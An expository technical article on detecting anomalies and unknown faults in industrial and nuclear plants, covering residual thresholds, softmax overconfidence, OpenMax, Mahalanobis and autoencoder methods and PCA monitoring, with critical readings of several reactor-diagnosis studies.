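# Anomaly detection as a safeguard against unforeseen plant failures and errors in a learned plant model

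## The plant, the learned model and the advisory system

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for data that depart from an established pattern. Engineers apply it to industrial plants, a term that can cover a nuclear reactor, a distillation column or a single cooling loop. Software compares current sensor readings with those expected from a healthy plant and raises a flag when the difference grows too large. The flag indicates only that something does not fit, and diagnosis comes afterwards.

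Operators run these plants from a control room and have a great deal to watch. *Staying Ahead of the Curve* (Menser, 2024) describes a proposal by two American national laboratories, Argonne and Idaho, to give operators a computerized operator support system, a set of tools for monitoring the plant and making timely decisions. This is an advisory system, meaning software that diagnoses the plant's state or recommends actions while people keep control.

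Many advisory systems contain a learned model, a description of the plant's behaviour that engineers fit to recorded or simulated data. A model that runs alongside the plant, takes in live data and supplies predictions for comparison is called a digital twin. The plant can fail in a way nobody anticipated, and the model can be wrong about a healthy plant. The detector, the part of the software that scores how unusual the data are, is meant to warn of both.

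### From a sensor reading to a recommendation

Cooper Nuclear Station, a boiling-water reactor on the Missouri River, has four fan units at the bottom of its drywell, the containment structure around the reactor vessel. The fans blow nitrogen over cooling coils. On 11 and 26 May 2018, two of them broke down unexpectedly, and the plant lost six days of operation. The fans had no vibration sensors that could have given warning. In *Subtle Process-Anomalies Detection Using Machine-Learning Methods* (2019), Al Rashdan, Griffel and colleagues searched the ordinary process data in the plant computer's archive for signs of the coming failures.

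A sensor on unit D, the first fan to fail, sent temperature readings to the plant computer, which stored them with the readings of 35 related instruments. The learned model, a neural network with a memory for earlier values, predicts each temperature reading from how these quantities moved together in the past. The detector compares the prediction with the measurement. For unit D the two diverged on 3 May, eight days before the fan broke. The same procedure detected a failing sensor on unit B two days ahead. The researchers had first tried two simpler methods, which group or isolate unusual points without regard to their order in time, but dropped both because they raised too many false alarms. They did all this after the event, knowing which fan had failed and when. The eight days therefore show how early the fault was detectable in the archived data, and no operator received a warning at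 the time.

The Cooper study only flags anomalies, whereas an advisory system also diagnoses them. Argonne National Laboratory describes how its program PRO-AID does this. The program builds a physics-based model from the plant's piping diagram and calculates values for quantities that no sensor measures. A reasoning module then identifies which component fault or failed sensor would be consistent with the readings. Once the deviation passes a threshold, the program lists candidate faults from most to least probable, and a large language model turns the reasoning into an explanation that an engineer can query. Argonne has used PRO-AID in studies with operators at a full-scale simulator and on plant data from two American utilities. Process Excellence Network's *US builds digital twins for nuclear reactors to enhance safety & efficiency* describes another Argonne digital twin, which can also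 recommend corrective actions.

The detector therefore runs between the model and the diagnosis, although some detectors score the raw readings before any prediction. Its position matters because every later step uses the same sensors and often the same model. If the model is wrong, the ranked list and the fluent explanation will contain the same error, and their wording may not reveal it.

### Residual, threshold and the two rates

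Most comparisons of this kind use the residual, the measured value minus the value the model predicts:

r = y − ŷ

Here y is the measurement and ŷ the prediction. Some residual is always present because sensors are noisy and no model is exact, so the detector raises a flag only when the size of r exceeds a threshold. In an invented example, the model predicts a drywell temperature of 111.0°F on a winter day and the sensor reads 114.5°F. The residual is +3.5°F, so a detector with a threshold of 3°F raises a flag.

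Engineers choose a threshold by running the detector on data whose true condition they know. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) gives the two usual measures. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal samples that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of faulty samples that it flags. For example, engineers might have 1,000 samples from the healthy plant and 200 from after a fan bearing began to fail. If 10 of the healthy samples and 150 of the faulty ones exceed a threshold of 3°F, the false-alarm rate is 1% and the detection rate is 75%. Lowering the threshold to 2°F might flag 60 healthy and 180 faulty samples, raising the rates to 6% and 90%. Moving the threshold improves one rate but worsens the other, so only a better model or better data can improve both.

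At one sample a minute, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 14 false flags a day from a single sensor, unless the software merges neighbouring flags. The detection rate doesn't measure how quickly a fault is detected. A detector that misses the first 50 faulty samples and catches the next 150 has the same 75% detection rate as one that misses every fourth sample, but it alerts the operator much later.

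### Limit alarms and automatic protection

Control rooms had alarms long before learned models. The international standard IEC 62682, as reproduced by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021), defines an alarm as a visible or audible signal to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. An alarm usually goes off when a measurement crosses a fixed value, or set point. In *An Applied Strategy for Using Empirical and Hybrid Models in Online Monitoring*, Al Rashdan, Abdel-Khalik and colleagues (2020) call set points the original method of anomaly detection, cheap and easy to understand. They explain that the method is insensitive because plants set the permitted bands wide to avoid false alarms and leave room for routine changes, so an alarm usually catches only values that are grossly in error.

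Cooper's drywell has a design limit of 135°F. It typically runs at about 111°F from autumn to spring and at 125 to 130°F in summer, when the river water that cools it is warmer. A reading of 125°F would be ordinary in July but very odd in January, and an alarm set near the limit would not sound in either month. A model that takes the river temperature into account can distinguish the two cases. In the invented example, the flag came about 20 degrees below the limit.

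An alarm also comes with a response. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance for chemical and oil installations from the British safety regulator, separates general alarms from those a company relies on to reduce the risk of a major accident. The second group needs more documentation, training, maintenance and testing, and the operator's role must be defined. When a detector flags a situation for which nobody wrote a procedure, the operator has no such defined response.

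The automatic protection system does not depend on the operator. Criterion 20 of the General Design Criteria in US federal regulations requires a nuclear plant's protection system to start the appropriate systems automatically to keep the fuel within its design limits during foreseeable disturbances. The *Standard Review Plan*, which guides reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers the whole path of a reactor trip, from the sensors to the devices that set the control rods moving. A trip on high pressure works the same way whatever raised the pressure, so it requires no diagnosis. The counterpart in chemical plants is the safety instrumented system.

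Criterion 24 requires the protection system to be separate from the control system, so that a single failure in the control system leaves the protection intact. The NRC's draft regulatory guide, *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), adds the requirement that a safety system be "predictable and repeatable", meaning that a given set of input signals must always produce the same output. A learned detector with frozen parameters might meet that particular requirement, but one that keeps adjusting itself to the plant could flag a reading in March and pass an identical reading in June. For now, the detector belongs in the advisory system, where it can warn people early, while the protection system acts at fixed limits. This leaves a gap, because bad advice that keeps the plant within those limits will not trip the protection system.

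### Why the list of faults is never complete

Serious accidents suggest that engineers cannot list every way a plant can fail and train a diagnostic program on each one, which increases the need to detect novelty. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts three core-melt accidents at commercial reactors in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000. The Reactor Safety Study, the first full-scope modern risk analysis, had predicted one in 20,000. The paper classes only Fukushima as a risk that analysts already knew. Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a factor the Reactor Safety Study had left out. At Chernobyl, the operators took wrong actions of a kind that existing analyses did not cover.

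Three accidents are too few for a precise ratio, and Benjamin and his co-authors concede that some would call Fukushima underappreciated as well. But their figures for the Space Shuttle show a similar pattern. They estimate that just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have predicted at the time. They say such analyses handle combinations of component failures well but complex interactions between subsystems badly.

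The NRC calls the problem completeness uncertainty. Analysts knowingly leave out some contributors because no method exists for modelling them or because they seem negligible. They miss others because nobody has recognised them, and they typically don't model the effects of ageing and organisational factors either. Analysts can use a bounding calculation to deal with known omissions. For unknown ones, the NRC relies on other means, such as safety margins. A diagnostic program trained on a fixed list of failures has no such margin, and it will identify a new failure as one on the list unless its designers have also provided a "don't know" answer.

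### How a learned model comes to be wrong

Model error, or model-plant mismatch, is a difference between the learned model and the healthy plant. Gaps in the training data are one cause. The Cooper archive had no period when only three fans ran under similar conditions, so when unit D stopped, the model had no basis for predicting the other three. Al Rashdan and colleagues report that this is why the model missed the failure of unit A two weeks later.

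More data do not always fix this problem. In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) point out that many methods pool all of the plant's past behaviour into a single description of what is normal. That description must cover every operating mode, or way of running the plant, such as full power, part load or startup. A moderate fault in one mode can therefore fall within the range that is normal for another. If the data leave out a mode, a legitimate change of conditions sets off false alarms.

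Developers often have to train on simulated data, despite the errors it introduces, because plants rarely fail, records of failures are patchy, and causing a fault on purpose is usually unacceptable. Werner, Arweiler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset*, could test their simulator against 119 laboratory distillation experiments. After they calibrated it on one experiment, it predicted the course of the others well. It could reproduce disturbances that amount to a changed control setting, but not foaming or sensor noise and drift, which its equations don't include. The combined dataset covers 36 of the 71 confirmed anomalies, so a model trained on such a simulator alone would have no examples of the other 35.

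A model that was accurate when installed can go out of date. Catalysts lose activity, heat exchangers foul, and a replacement pump may deliver slightly more flow than the old one. The plant may still be in good order after each of these changes, but the relations in the training data no longer hold. PRO-AID recalibrates its parameters during operation to account for such changes. This is risky because the parameters can also adjust to a slowly growing fault.

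### The Tennessee Eastman process

Much of the evidence on detectors comes from one simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. Downs and Vogel published it in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (1993) as a test problem for control engineers, with 12 adjustable valves and 41 measurements. A reactor, a condenser, a separator, a recycle compressor and a stripper turn four gaseous reactants into two liquid products, G and H. The usual datasets record 52 variables every three minutes, leaving out one valve that never moves. In the version that Ammar Khodja and colleagues used, each faulty run lasts 48 hours and the fault begins after eight. This version has 20 fault types: seven step changes, five random variations, one slow drift in the reaction, two sticking valves and five disturbances of undisclosed nature. The simulator also shuts down if the process violates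 set limits, which in *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) ended two of the 20 fault runs early, about 7 and 12 hours into the fault. An extended simulator offers several operating modes; *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses, among others, the base case with equal masses of G and H and a mode with nine parts G to one part H. According to Werner and colleagues, this fictitious plant was until recently the only source of openly available chemical process data. That explains its popularity, but it is also a reason for caution about results that rest on it alone.

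### The two questions a flag raises

On a simulator, the researcher knows what caused a flag. An operator sees only the flag and has to judge whether the plant is in trouble and whether the model can still be trusted. If the plant is in trouble, the operator may reduce power or send a crew to look. An operator who can't trust the model has to set aside the system's advice, including any advice about whether the plant is in trouble.

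Whether the plant is healthy and whether the model is reliable are separate questions. In early May 2018 the Cooper model was sound, but a fan was about to fail. After 11 May the plant was running on three fans, a condition absent from the training data, and a second fan was also heading for failure. An operator who blamed every deviation on the unfamiliar three-fan condition would have been right about the model but would still have lost the second fan.

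## Recognising a pattern the system was never trained on

Many advisory systems diagnose plant failures with a classifier, a learned model that assigns the current readings to one of several classes, such as normal operation, a pump failure or a pipe leak. Engineers train it on labelled examples of each class. If a failure fits none of these classes, the classifier still assigns it to one of them, often with a high probability, so the operator may open the procedure for the wrong accident. To flag such a failure as unknown, the system needs a measure of how far the readings lie from the training data.

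### Why a classifier names a known fault

The problem arises in the last step of the calculation. A neural network for N classes computes a score v for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(class j) = exp(v_j) / [exp(v_1) + exp(v_2) + … + exp(v_N)]

A softmax classifier's probabilities always add up to 1 across the classes it was trained on, which leaves nothing for "none of the above". Suppose engineers train a network on two reactor accidents, a loss of coolant and a ruptured steam generator tube. A steam line then breaks, which is neither, and the network gives loss of coolant a score of 6 and tube rupture a score of 1. Softmax turns these into a 99.3% probability of loss of coolant. That figure depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it can be just as high when the readings look nothing like a loss of coolant in the training data.

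Bendale and Boult (2015) report in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that a cut-off on the highest softmax probability catches only a small fraction of unknown inputs. The cut-off relies on unfamiliar readings producing roughly equal scores for all classes. Raising the largest score always raises its probability, however far the input is from the training examples, so the region where softmax is nearly certain of a class is unbounded. Adding an "other" class doesn't solve the problem either, because engineers can fill it only with examples they already have.

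### The early case for "don't know"

Smyth and Mellstrom (1992), in *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis*, wanted a classifier for NASA equipment that could reject faults it had not been trained on. They wrote that the learned model "must know the boundaries of its own experience". Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, noted that industry was reluctant to use neural networks because nobody could show that their outputs would stay reliable in routine service. Novel input was an important potential source of error, so Bishop proposed a numerical measure of novelty, related it to the reliability of the network's outputs, and demonstrated it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines.

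Reactor engineers Bartal, Lin and Uhrig made the same argument that year in *Nuclear power plants transient diagnostics using LVQ* (1994), subtitled "some networks don't know that they don't know". They argued that any classifier meant to help a reactor operator should output "don't know" for a novel transient, meaning a departure from steady operation that its stored knowledge does not cover. The problem mainly affected the multilayer perceptron, the standard network of the time, which passes the readings through successive layers of weighted sums. Training places boundaries between the classes but gives the network no measure of how close new data are to the training examples. Learning vector quantization (LVQ) stores typical patterns for each class and assigns new data to the class of the nearest pattern, so it already computes a distance.

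In a second paper, Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1995) used a probabilistic neural network, which estimates how densely the training examples of each class lie around a new reading. If the reading has a low probability of matching any learned pattern, the network returns "don't know". They demonstrated it on simulator data for unit 1 of the San Onofre plant in California. They also noted that, because the method relies on proximity to stored cases, the program can justify a diagnosis by showing the operator the most similar one.

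Attieh, Gribok and colleagues, in *Pattern Recognition Techniques for Transient Detection to Enhance Nuclear Reactors' Operational Safety*, tried to recognise unfamiliar patterns without a distance measure. They trained a separate network for each accident to accept that accident and reject the others. If no network produced an output very close to the expected value, the system would answer "don't know". Their data came from the simulator of the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee and covered eight accidents, each at three severities and two power levels. This method is stricter than a single softmax because all eight networks can reject the same reading. But each network was trained to reject only the other seven accidents, so it could still accept a ninth.

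### An extra state for the unknown

Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, combined two kinds of model. A discriminative model, such as the usual neural network, learns only what separates the known classes. A generative model learns how the training data are distributed and can therefore recognise a reading from a region where there were hardly any. Smyth left the choice between known faults to the network, and used the generative model to calculate the probability of an additional state called "unknown":

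P(unknown | x) = p(x | unknown) P(unknown) / [p(x | unknown) P(unknown) + p(x | known) P(known)]

Here x stands for the readings, and p(x | known) is the density of the training data at that point. P(unknown) is the designer's estimate of how often something unlisted happens. If P(unknown) is 5% and the density for unknown states is 0.1 everywhere, the probability of "unknown" is about 0.3% where the training data have a density of 2.0, and 84% where their density is only 0.001. The network's probabilities for the known states are then scaled to sum to the remainder.

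Smyth ran the system on a 34-metre antenna at Goldstone, California, that NASA uses to communicate with spacecraft. The network had learned normal operation and three common faults. During a trial with deliberately introduced faults, the system reported the unknown state between the eighth and tenth minutes, when nobody had introduced a fault. A later inspection of the sensor data showed large transients of unknown origin, which explained what had looked like a false alarm. Without the generative part, the network had also detected something abnormal then, but classified it as one of the three known faults. This single episode is valuable because the novel pattern was real and unplanned.

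Smyth also left known faults out of the network's training and presented them to the complete system, which assigned them all to the unknown state. This is a withheld-class test, in which a known fault type stands in for an unknown one. Most later studies rely on this test, although a fault that engineers already know about may be easier to recognise than one nobody has imagined.

The method's main weakness, as Smyth acknowledged, is that someone has to specify p(x | unknown), the distribution of readings in conditions that nobody has described. Smyth called this problem "basically ill-posed". The antenna system used a flat distribution over a bounded range. A designer can avoid this assumption by setting a threshold directly on the density or distance, but then has to justify the threshold.

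### Distance when sensors move together

Ordinary straight-line distance is a poor guide in a plant because many readings rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

μ is the mean of the training data and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how closely it follows the others. Imagine a temperature and a pressure with a correlation of 0.9, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. A reading with both two units high is 2.8 units from the mean in a straight line. So is one with the temperature two units high and the pressure two units low. Their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9. The first reading is a moderately hot day at the plant, whereas the second breaks the usual relation between the two sensors, even though neither sensor alone is far out of range.

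*Generalized Out-of-distribution Fault Diagnosis (GOOFD) via Internal Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure to let a classifier answer "don't know". The method applies the measure to features that a neural network extracts from the readings, and sets a threshold at a chosen quantile of the training samples' distances. Any sample beyond the threshold goes into an extra class, N + 1, regardless of the class the classifier chose. If the quantile is 99%, 1% of the training samples exceed the threshold. Setting the threshold therefore requires no examples of unknown faults, but it also doesn't show how many such faults will exceed it.

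Wang and colleagues use one mean for all the known classes. If the normal data lie on one side of that mean and a known fault on the other, a new fault halfway between them could have a very small distance from the mean. Measuring the distance to each class separately is safer.

### OpenMax step by step

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult designed for image recognition, does this for a network that is already trained. It replaces the softmax step and leaves the rest of the network alone. It measures distance between activation vectors, the lists of class scores v_1 to v_N that would otherwise go into softmax. Kim, Chae and Koo (2024), in *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, adapted it to reactor accidents at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI). Preparation takes three steps:

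1. Run the training data through the network and keep the examples that it classifies correctly.
2. For each class n, average the activation vectors to get a mean vector μ_n, and measure the distance from every example to that mean.
3. Take the η largest distances (η is the Greek letter eta, a number the engineer chooses) and fit a Weibull distribution to them, a curve that statisticians often use for extreme values.

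Diagnosing a new reading takes three more:

4. Measure the distance d_n from the new activation vector to each class mean, and use the fitted curve to convert it into a rejection probability, ω_n = 1 − exp{−[(d_n − τ_n)/λ_n]^κ_n}. The constants τ, λ and κ come from the fit. The result is near 0 for a typical member of the class and near 1 for a reading farther out than almost all of them.
5. Transfer that share of each score to a new class 0, "unknown": v′_n = (1 − ω_n) v_n for the known classes, and v′_0 = ω_1 v_1 + … + ω_N v_N.
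6. Apply softmax to all N + 1 revised scores.

In the invented steam-line example, the scores were 6 for loss of coolant and 1 for tube rupture. Suppose the reading is far from both class means, with rejection probabilities of 0.9 and 1. The revised scores are 0.6 and 0, and the unknown class receives 5.4 + 1 = 6.4, which gives it a probability of 99.5%. A genuine loss of coolant with the same two original scores might have rejection probabilities of 0.02 and 1. Loss of coolant would then keep a score of 5.88, against 1.12 for "unknown", and would remain the diagnosis with a probability of 98.9%.

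The calculation can give "unknown" a low probability even when a reading resembles nothing in the training data. If such a reading scores 0.5 and −3 for the two known classes, and both rejection probabilities are 1, the known classes' scores each become 0 and the score for "unknown" becomes −2.5. The probability of "unknown" is then only 4%. To catch such cases, Bendale and Boult's original version also rejects any reading whose highest probability is below a second threshold. They say this is still necessary because some unknown inputs produce low scores for every class.

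Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 from the network's 1,000 classes, 15,000 of other things, and 15,000 artificial patterns made to fool the network. OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the plain network, but only 3,450 more than softmax with the best possible cut-off. It generally failed to reject close relatives of a known class, such as an unfamiliar kind of shark. Similarly, a leak in a plant just downstream of a known leak might pass as the known one. This mistake does a great deal of harm only if the two leaks call for different responses.

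OpenMax can miss some new faults whatever the value of η. It measures distance after the network has reduced the readings to a few scores, and the network learned to keep only what helps distinguish the known faults. If a new fault shows up mainly in a sensor that was useless for that purpose, its activation vector may look ordinary.

### The Korean test with withheld accidents

Kim and colleagues used KAERI's compact nuclear simulator, which represents a 900-megawatt pressurized-water reactor with three coolant loops. They simulated a loss of coolant, a ruptured steam generator tube and a break in the main steam line, varying the size and location of the breaks. The classifier received 19 signals in five-minute windows. The researchers withheld each type of accident in turn and trained networks on the other two.

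They also tried three activation functions, the formulas that units in the inner layers apply to their inputs. ReLU sets negative values to zero, ELU lets them level off at a negative limit, and tanh maps all values to between −1 and 1. This produced nine networks, which all classified the accidents they were trained on without error before OpenMax was added. The table gives the share of windows from the withheld accident that OpenMax labelled as unknown.

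| Withheld accident | ELU | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main steam line break | 99.06% | 89.38% | 37.77% |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Loss of coolant | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Eight of the nine results look good or very good. With ReLU, however, the system would have diagnosed 62% of the steam-line-break windows as a loss of coolant or a tube rupture. With OpenMax in place, it still classified 100% and 98.92% of the windows from those two accidents correctly, so an engineer who had checked only the known accidents would have had no reason to prefer ELU.

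Kim and colleagues do not yet know why the activation function matters so much. Their experiment can't settle the question because it has only one network for each combination, and two networks with the same design can differ depending on their random starting values. The small number of classes may also contribute. With only two trained accidents, the network reduces 19 signals to an activation vector of two numbers before OpenMax measures any distance.

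The choice of η makes even the good results look better than they should. Kim and colleagues repeated each experiment with different values and reported the one with the highest mean accuracy. An earlier version of the study, Kim, Chae and Koo's *Detection of Untrained Class for Accident Diagnosis Model* (2024), specifies that this mean includes the withheld accident. They tried values from 10 to 300, and the best was 50 with the steam line break withheld, 30 with the tube rupture and 120 with the loss of coolant. They therefore tuned η partly on the accident that was supposed to be unknown, which is impossible at a real plant, as they recognise. They suggest choosing η by withholding known accidents, which is sensible, but a fair test would choose η with one accident withheld and then measure the detection rate on a different one. Three accidents are too few for this, since only one would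 be left for training.

The sample is also smaller than it seems. The later paper lists 1,116 windows of steam line breaks from 36 combinations of size, loop and location, or 31 windows for each. They start ten seconds apart, so neighbouring windows share 290 of their 300 seconds. The percentages don't fit that total, because no whole number out of 1,116 rounds to any of the three. They fit 737, 665 and 281 windows out of 744, the total in the earlier version. With either total, the windows come from a few dozen runs of one simulator.

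### The Chosun "unknown event" function

An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, provides another measure of distance. It learns to reconstruct the kind of data it was trained on, so a poor reconstruction suggests something new. *Accident diagnosis algorithm with untrained accident identification during power-increasing operation* paired an autoencoder with a diagnostic network because neural networks otherwise cannot output "do not know". Kim (2022), a master's thesis at Chosun University in South Korea titled *Development of Diagnostic and Prognostic Algorithms for Nuclear Power Plant*, applied a similar method to the less severe abnormal events that precede accidents. This Kim is not the KAERI researcher.

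The Chosun program checks for an unknown event before it attempts a diagnosis. Its autoencoder is variational, which means that it returns a mean μ and a variance σ² for every input instead of a single reconstructed value. It also has recurrent layers, which carry information from one second to the next. It receives sequences of ten seconds with 139 inputs, including temperatures, pressures and the states of valves and pumps. The anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood of the actual readings. For a single input x with a normal distribution, that is

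−ln p(x) = ½ ln(2πσ²) + (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

so the score grows with the square of the reconstruction error. The threshold is the mean score of the training data plus three standard deviations, which came to 0.923. Above it, the operator sees the message "Unknown event occurrence". Below it, a second network names the most probable known event, and an autoencoder trained on that event alone checks whether the readings really fit. If they don't, the program tries the next most probable event.

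Kim simulated 20 abnormal events on the same type of simulator as the KAERI team and added noise to the signals. Kim used 15 of the events for training and left out five: a pressurizer level sensor stuck high, a stopped charging pump, the loss of two feedwater pumps, an isolated steam line and a leaking steam generator tube. On 57,309 test sequences, the function distinguished trained from untrained events with 96.72% accuracy.

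Only 9,322 of those sequences, or 16%, came from untrained events, so a program that labelled every sequence "known" would have been 83.7% accurate. The reported accuracy leaves about 1,880 errors, and the thesis doesn't give the split between false alarms and misses. If they were all false alarms, the function flagged every untrained sequence and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the trained ones, but if they were all misses, it caught only 80% of the untrained ones. The threshold was meant to make false alarms rare. In a normal distribution, about 0.13% of values lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, which would be roughly 65 of the trained sequences. If the threshold worked as designed, nearly all the errors were untrained events that passed as known.

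The test data were not fully independent either. According to the thesis, 115 of the 149 test cases were also used to set the thresholds for this function and the later check. Only 100 of the 149 involved trained events, so at least 15 of the 115 must have been examples of the "unknown" events. This seems to conflict with the statement elsewhere that the threshold comes from the training scores alone. If the test cases did influence it, the 96.72% partly measures fit to the test. Kim also scaled the inputs using the highest and lowest values from all 558 simulations, including the untrained events. The effect of this is harder to predict, but scaling based on the training data alone could have pushed some unknown readings outside the normal range and made them easier to flag.

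The leaking steam generator tube accounts for 36 of the 49 cases from the five untrained events, and the charging pump for just one. The thesis does not report results separately for each event, so the function could have done well on the leak and badly on the other four without much effect on the total. The result for the stuck level sensor would have been particularly interesting, since the training data included the same sensor failing in the opposite direction.

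### Open-set fault diagnosis in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now call this task open-set fault diagnosis, in which the program has to classify known faults correctly and reject unknown ones. Recent work has turned to plants with several operating modes, which are difficult for OpenMax because the same fault can produce one cluster of activation vectors at one production rate and a separate cluster at another. The class mean then falls in the empty space between the clusters, and a boundary wide enough to include both also includes that space, where an unknown fault may lie.

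Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, divide each class into as many clusters as there are modes. For each cluster, they compute a Mahalanobis distance and fit a Weibull curve. The ordinary classifier first assigns a new reading to a class, and the reading must then lie close enough to the nearest cluster in that class. They train the network to keep each cluster compact, which leaves more space between clusters and makes unknown patterns easier to distinguish.

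On the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant, they ran 18 tests with different pairs of modes and one of three withheld faults. Their method averaged 98.03% accuracy and OpenMax 73.15%. OpenMax scored 92 to 94% when the withheld fault was the loss of feed A, a gross failure, but only 54 to 67% when it was fault 20, one of the disturbances whose nature is undisclosed.

These accuracies need the same care as the Chosun figure, though the unknown fault makes up much more of this test set, about 43% based on the simulation lengths. The test set includes all of that fault's samples but only a tenth of those from each known class. A method that classified every known sample correctly and never answered "unknown" would therefore score about 57%. OpenMax, at 54%, was recognising almost none of fault 20. Li and colleagues also report the errors separately, which makes their result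 much easier to judge. Their method accepted 1.28% of unknown samples as known and rejected 1.12% of known samples as unknown.

They repeated the comparison on a physical test rig at Wuhan University of Technology, a heating and cooling loop with two faults, a blocked pump and a blocked pipe. When they withheld each fault in turn, their method averaged 99.69% and OpenMax averaged 47.76%. ViM, an older method from image recognition, reached 99.46% on the rig but only 73.87% on the Tennessee Eastman process. This suggests that good performance on one plant is a weak basis for choosing a method for another. All these tests also used the same operating modes as training, so they don't measure the false-alarm rate for a healthy plant in a new mode.

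*Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) addresses the harder case, in which both the fault and the working condition were absent from training. Other studies focus on individual reactor components. *Towards Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Reactor Coolant Pumps under Unknown Fault Conditions* applies class-by-class reconstruction to pump vibration, which is similar to the second check in the Chosun program. *An intelligent fault detection method for PWR-type nuclear power plants* (Arshad, Peng and colleagues, 2025) extends fault classification in feedwater heaters to unknown faults.

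A large language model used for diagnosis also needs a way to answer "don't know". In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026), the prompt for the Tennessee Eastman process gives a "complete list" of six candidates, normal operation and five faults, and asks the model to choose one. That is reasonable in an experiment where every case is on the list. In a control room, the same prompt would force the model to give an unknown fault a known diagnosis, just as softmax does. Adding "unknown" to the list would take one line, but the model would also need evidence for choosing it, such as a distance score from a detector.

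## Comparing the model's predictions with the plant's measurements

A detector can also work without fault classes. Engineers train a model only on data from the healthy plant, and the software raises a flag when the measurements keep differing from the model's predictions. It can therefore flag unforeseen faults as well as familiar ones, provided they affect the measurements.

Al Rashdan and colleagues write each measurement as the sum of a part the model predicts and an unexplained residual. They point out that the data alone don't determine this split, because there is one equation with two unknowns. A very flexible model might fit a slow drift as if it were ordinary behaviour, while a rigid one leaves normal variation in the residual. The choice of model therefore affects which faults the detector can find. Nuclear plants often buy this kind of software, sold as "advanced pattern recognition",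 without being able to see how it works.

### Principal component monitoring

Many sensors in a plant move together because a few causes, such as the power level or the weather, drive most of them. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these common movements. It first scales each variable to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. It then finds the combination of variables that varies most in the training data, followed by the combination that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Engineers keep the leading combinations, called components, and treat the rest as noise. For a scaled reading z, the method calculates:

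t = Pᵀz  (the reading's position along the retained components)

T² = tᵀΛ⁻¹t  (Hotelling's T-squared)

Q = ‖z − Pt‖²  (the squared prediction error)

The columns of P define the retained components, and Λ contains their variances in the training data. The product Pt is the model's prediction, so Q is the sum of the squared residuals. T² measures how far the reading lies from the centre of the training data along the retained components, relative to their normal variation.

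*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) uses both statistics on a simulated acetone plant, where a large language model chooses the operator's response to faults. The monitor receives 34 process measurements and the outputs of eight controllers. The controller outputs are useful because a good controller can keep its sensor's reading near normal during a fault. When the researchers made the cooling water 3°C warmer, the pressure in the distillation column changed by at most 0.011 bar, but the controller opened the cooling-water valve from about 60% to 69%.

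The model was fitted to 3,040 samples, about 25 hours of simulated normal operation, and keeps 23 components, which account for 95.6% of the variance. The threshold for each statistic is the higher of the theoretical 99th percentile and the one observed in the training data. For T², the theoretical value was 42.1 and the observed value was 67.9. The theoretical value assumes normally distributed data, but the training runs included disturbances that don't fit this assumption. With the theoretical limit, the monitor would have flagged more than 1% of the healthy training samples.

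### An example with two sensors

For example, two temperature sensors at neighbouring points in a cooling loop might give scaled readings with a correlation of 0.98. PCA finds one component along which both readings rise and fall together, with a variance of 1.98, and another along which one rises as the other falls, with a variance of 0.02. The engineer keeps the first component and treats the second as residual. If the data are normally distributed, the 99% thresholds are about 6.6 for T² and 0.13 for Q.

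| Reading (sensor A, sensor B) | Model's prediction | T² | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 16.2 | 0 |
| (1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | 0 | 4.5 |
| (3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.3 | 4.5 |

For the reading (4, 4), the position along the shared component is t = (4 + 4)/√2 = 5.66, so T² = 5.66²/1.98 = 16.2. The model reproduces the reading exactly, so Q is zero. For (1.5, −1.5), the two values cancel, so t is zero and the model predicts (0, 0). This gives Q = 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, 225 times the normal residual variance of 0.02.

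At (4, 4), both sensors are far outside their usual range but still agree with each other. At (1.5, −1.5), each sensor looks ordinary on its own, since a healthy one is at least this far from its mean about 13% of the time, but the two no longer agree. The Mahalanobis distance would flag both points, at 4.0 and 15, but it combines the two kinds of departure into one number.

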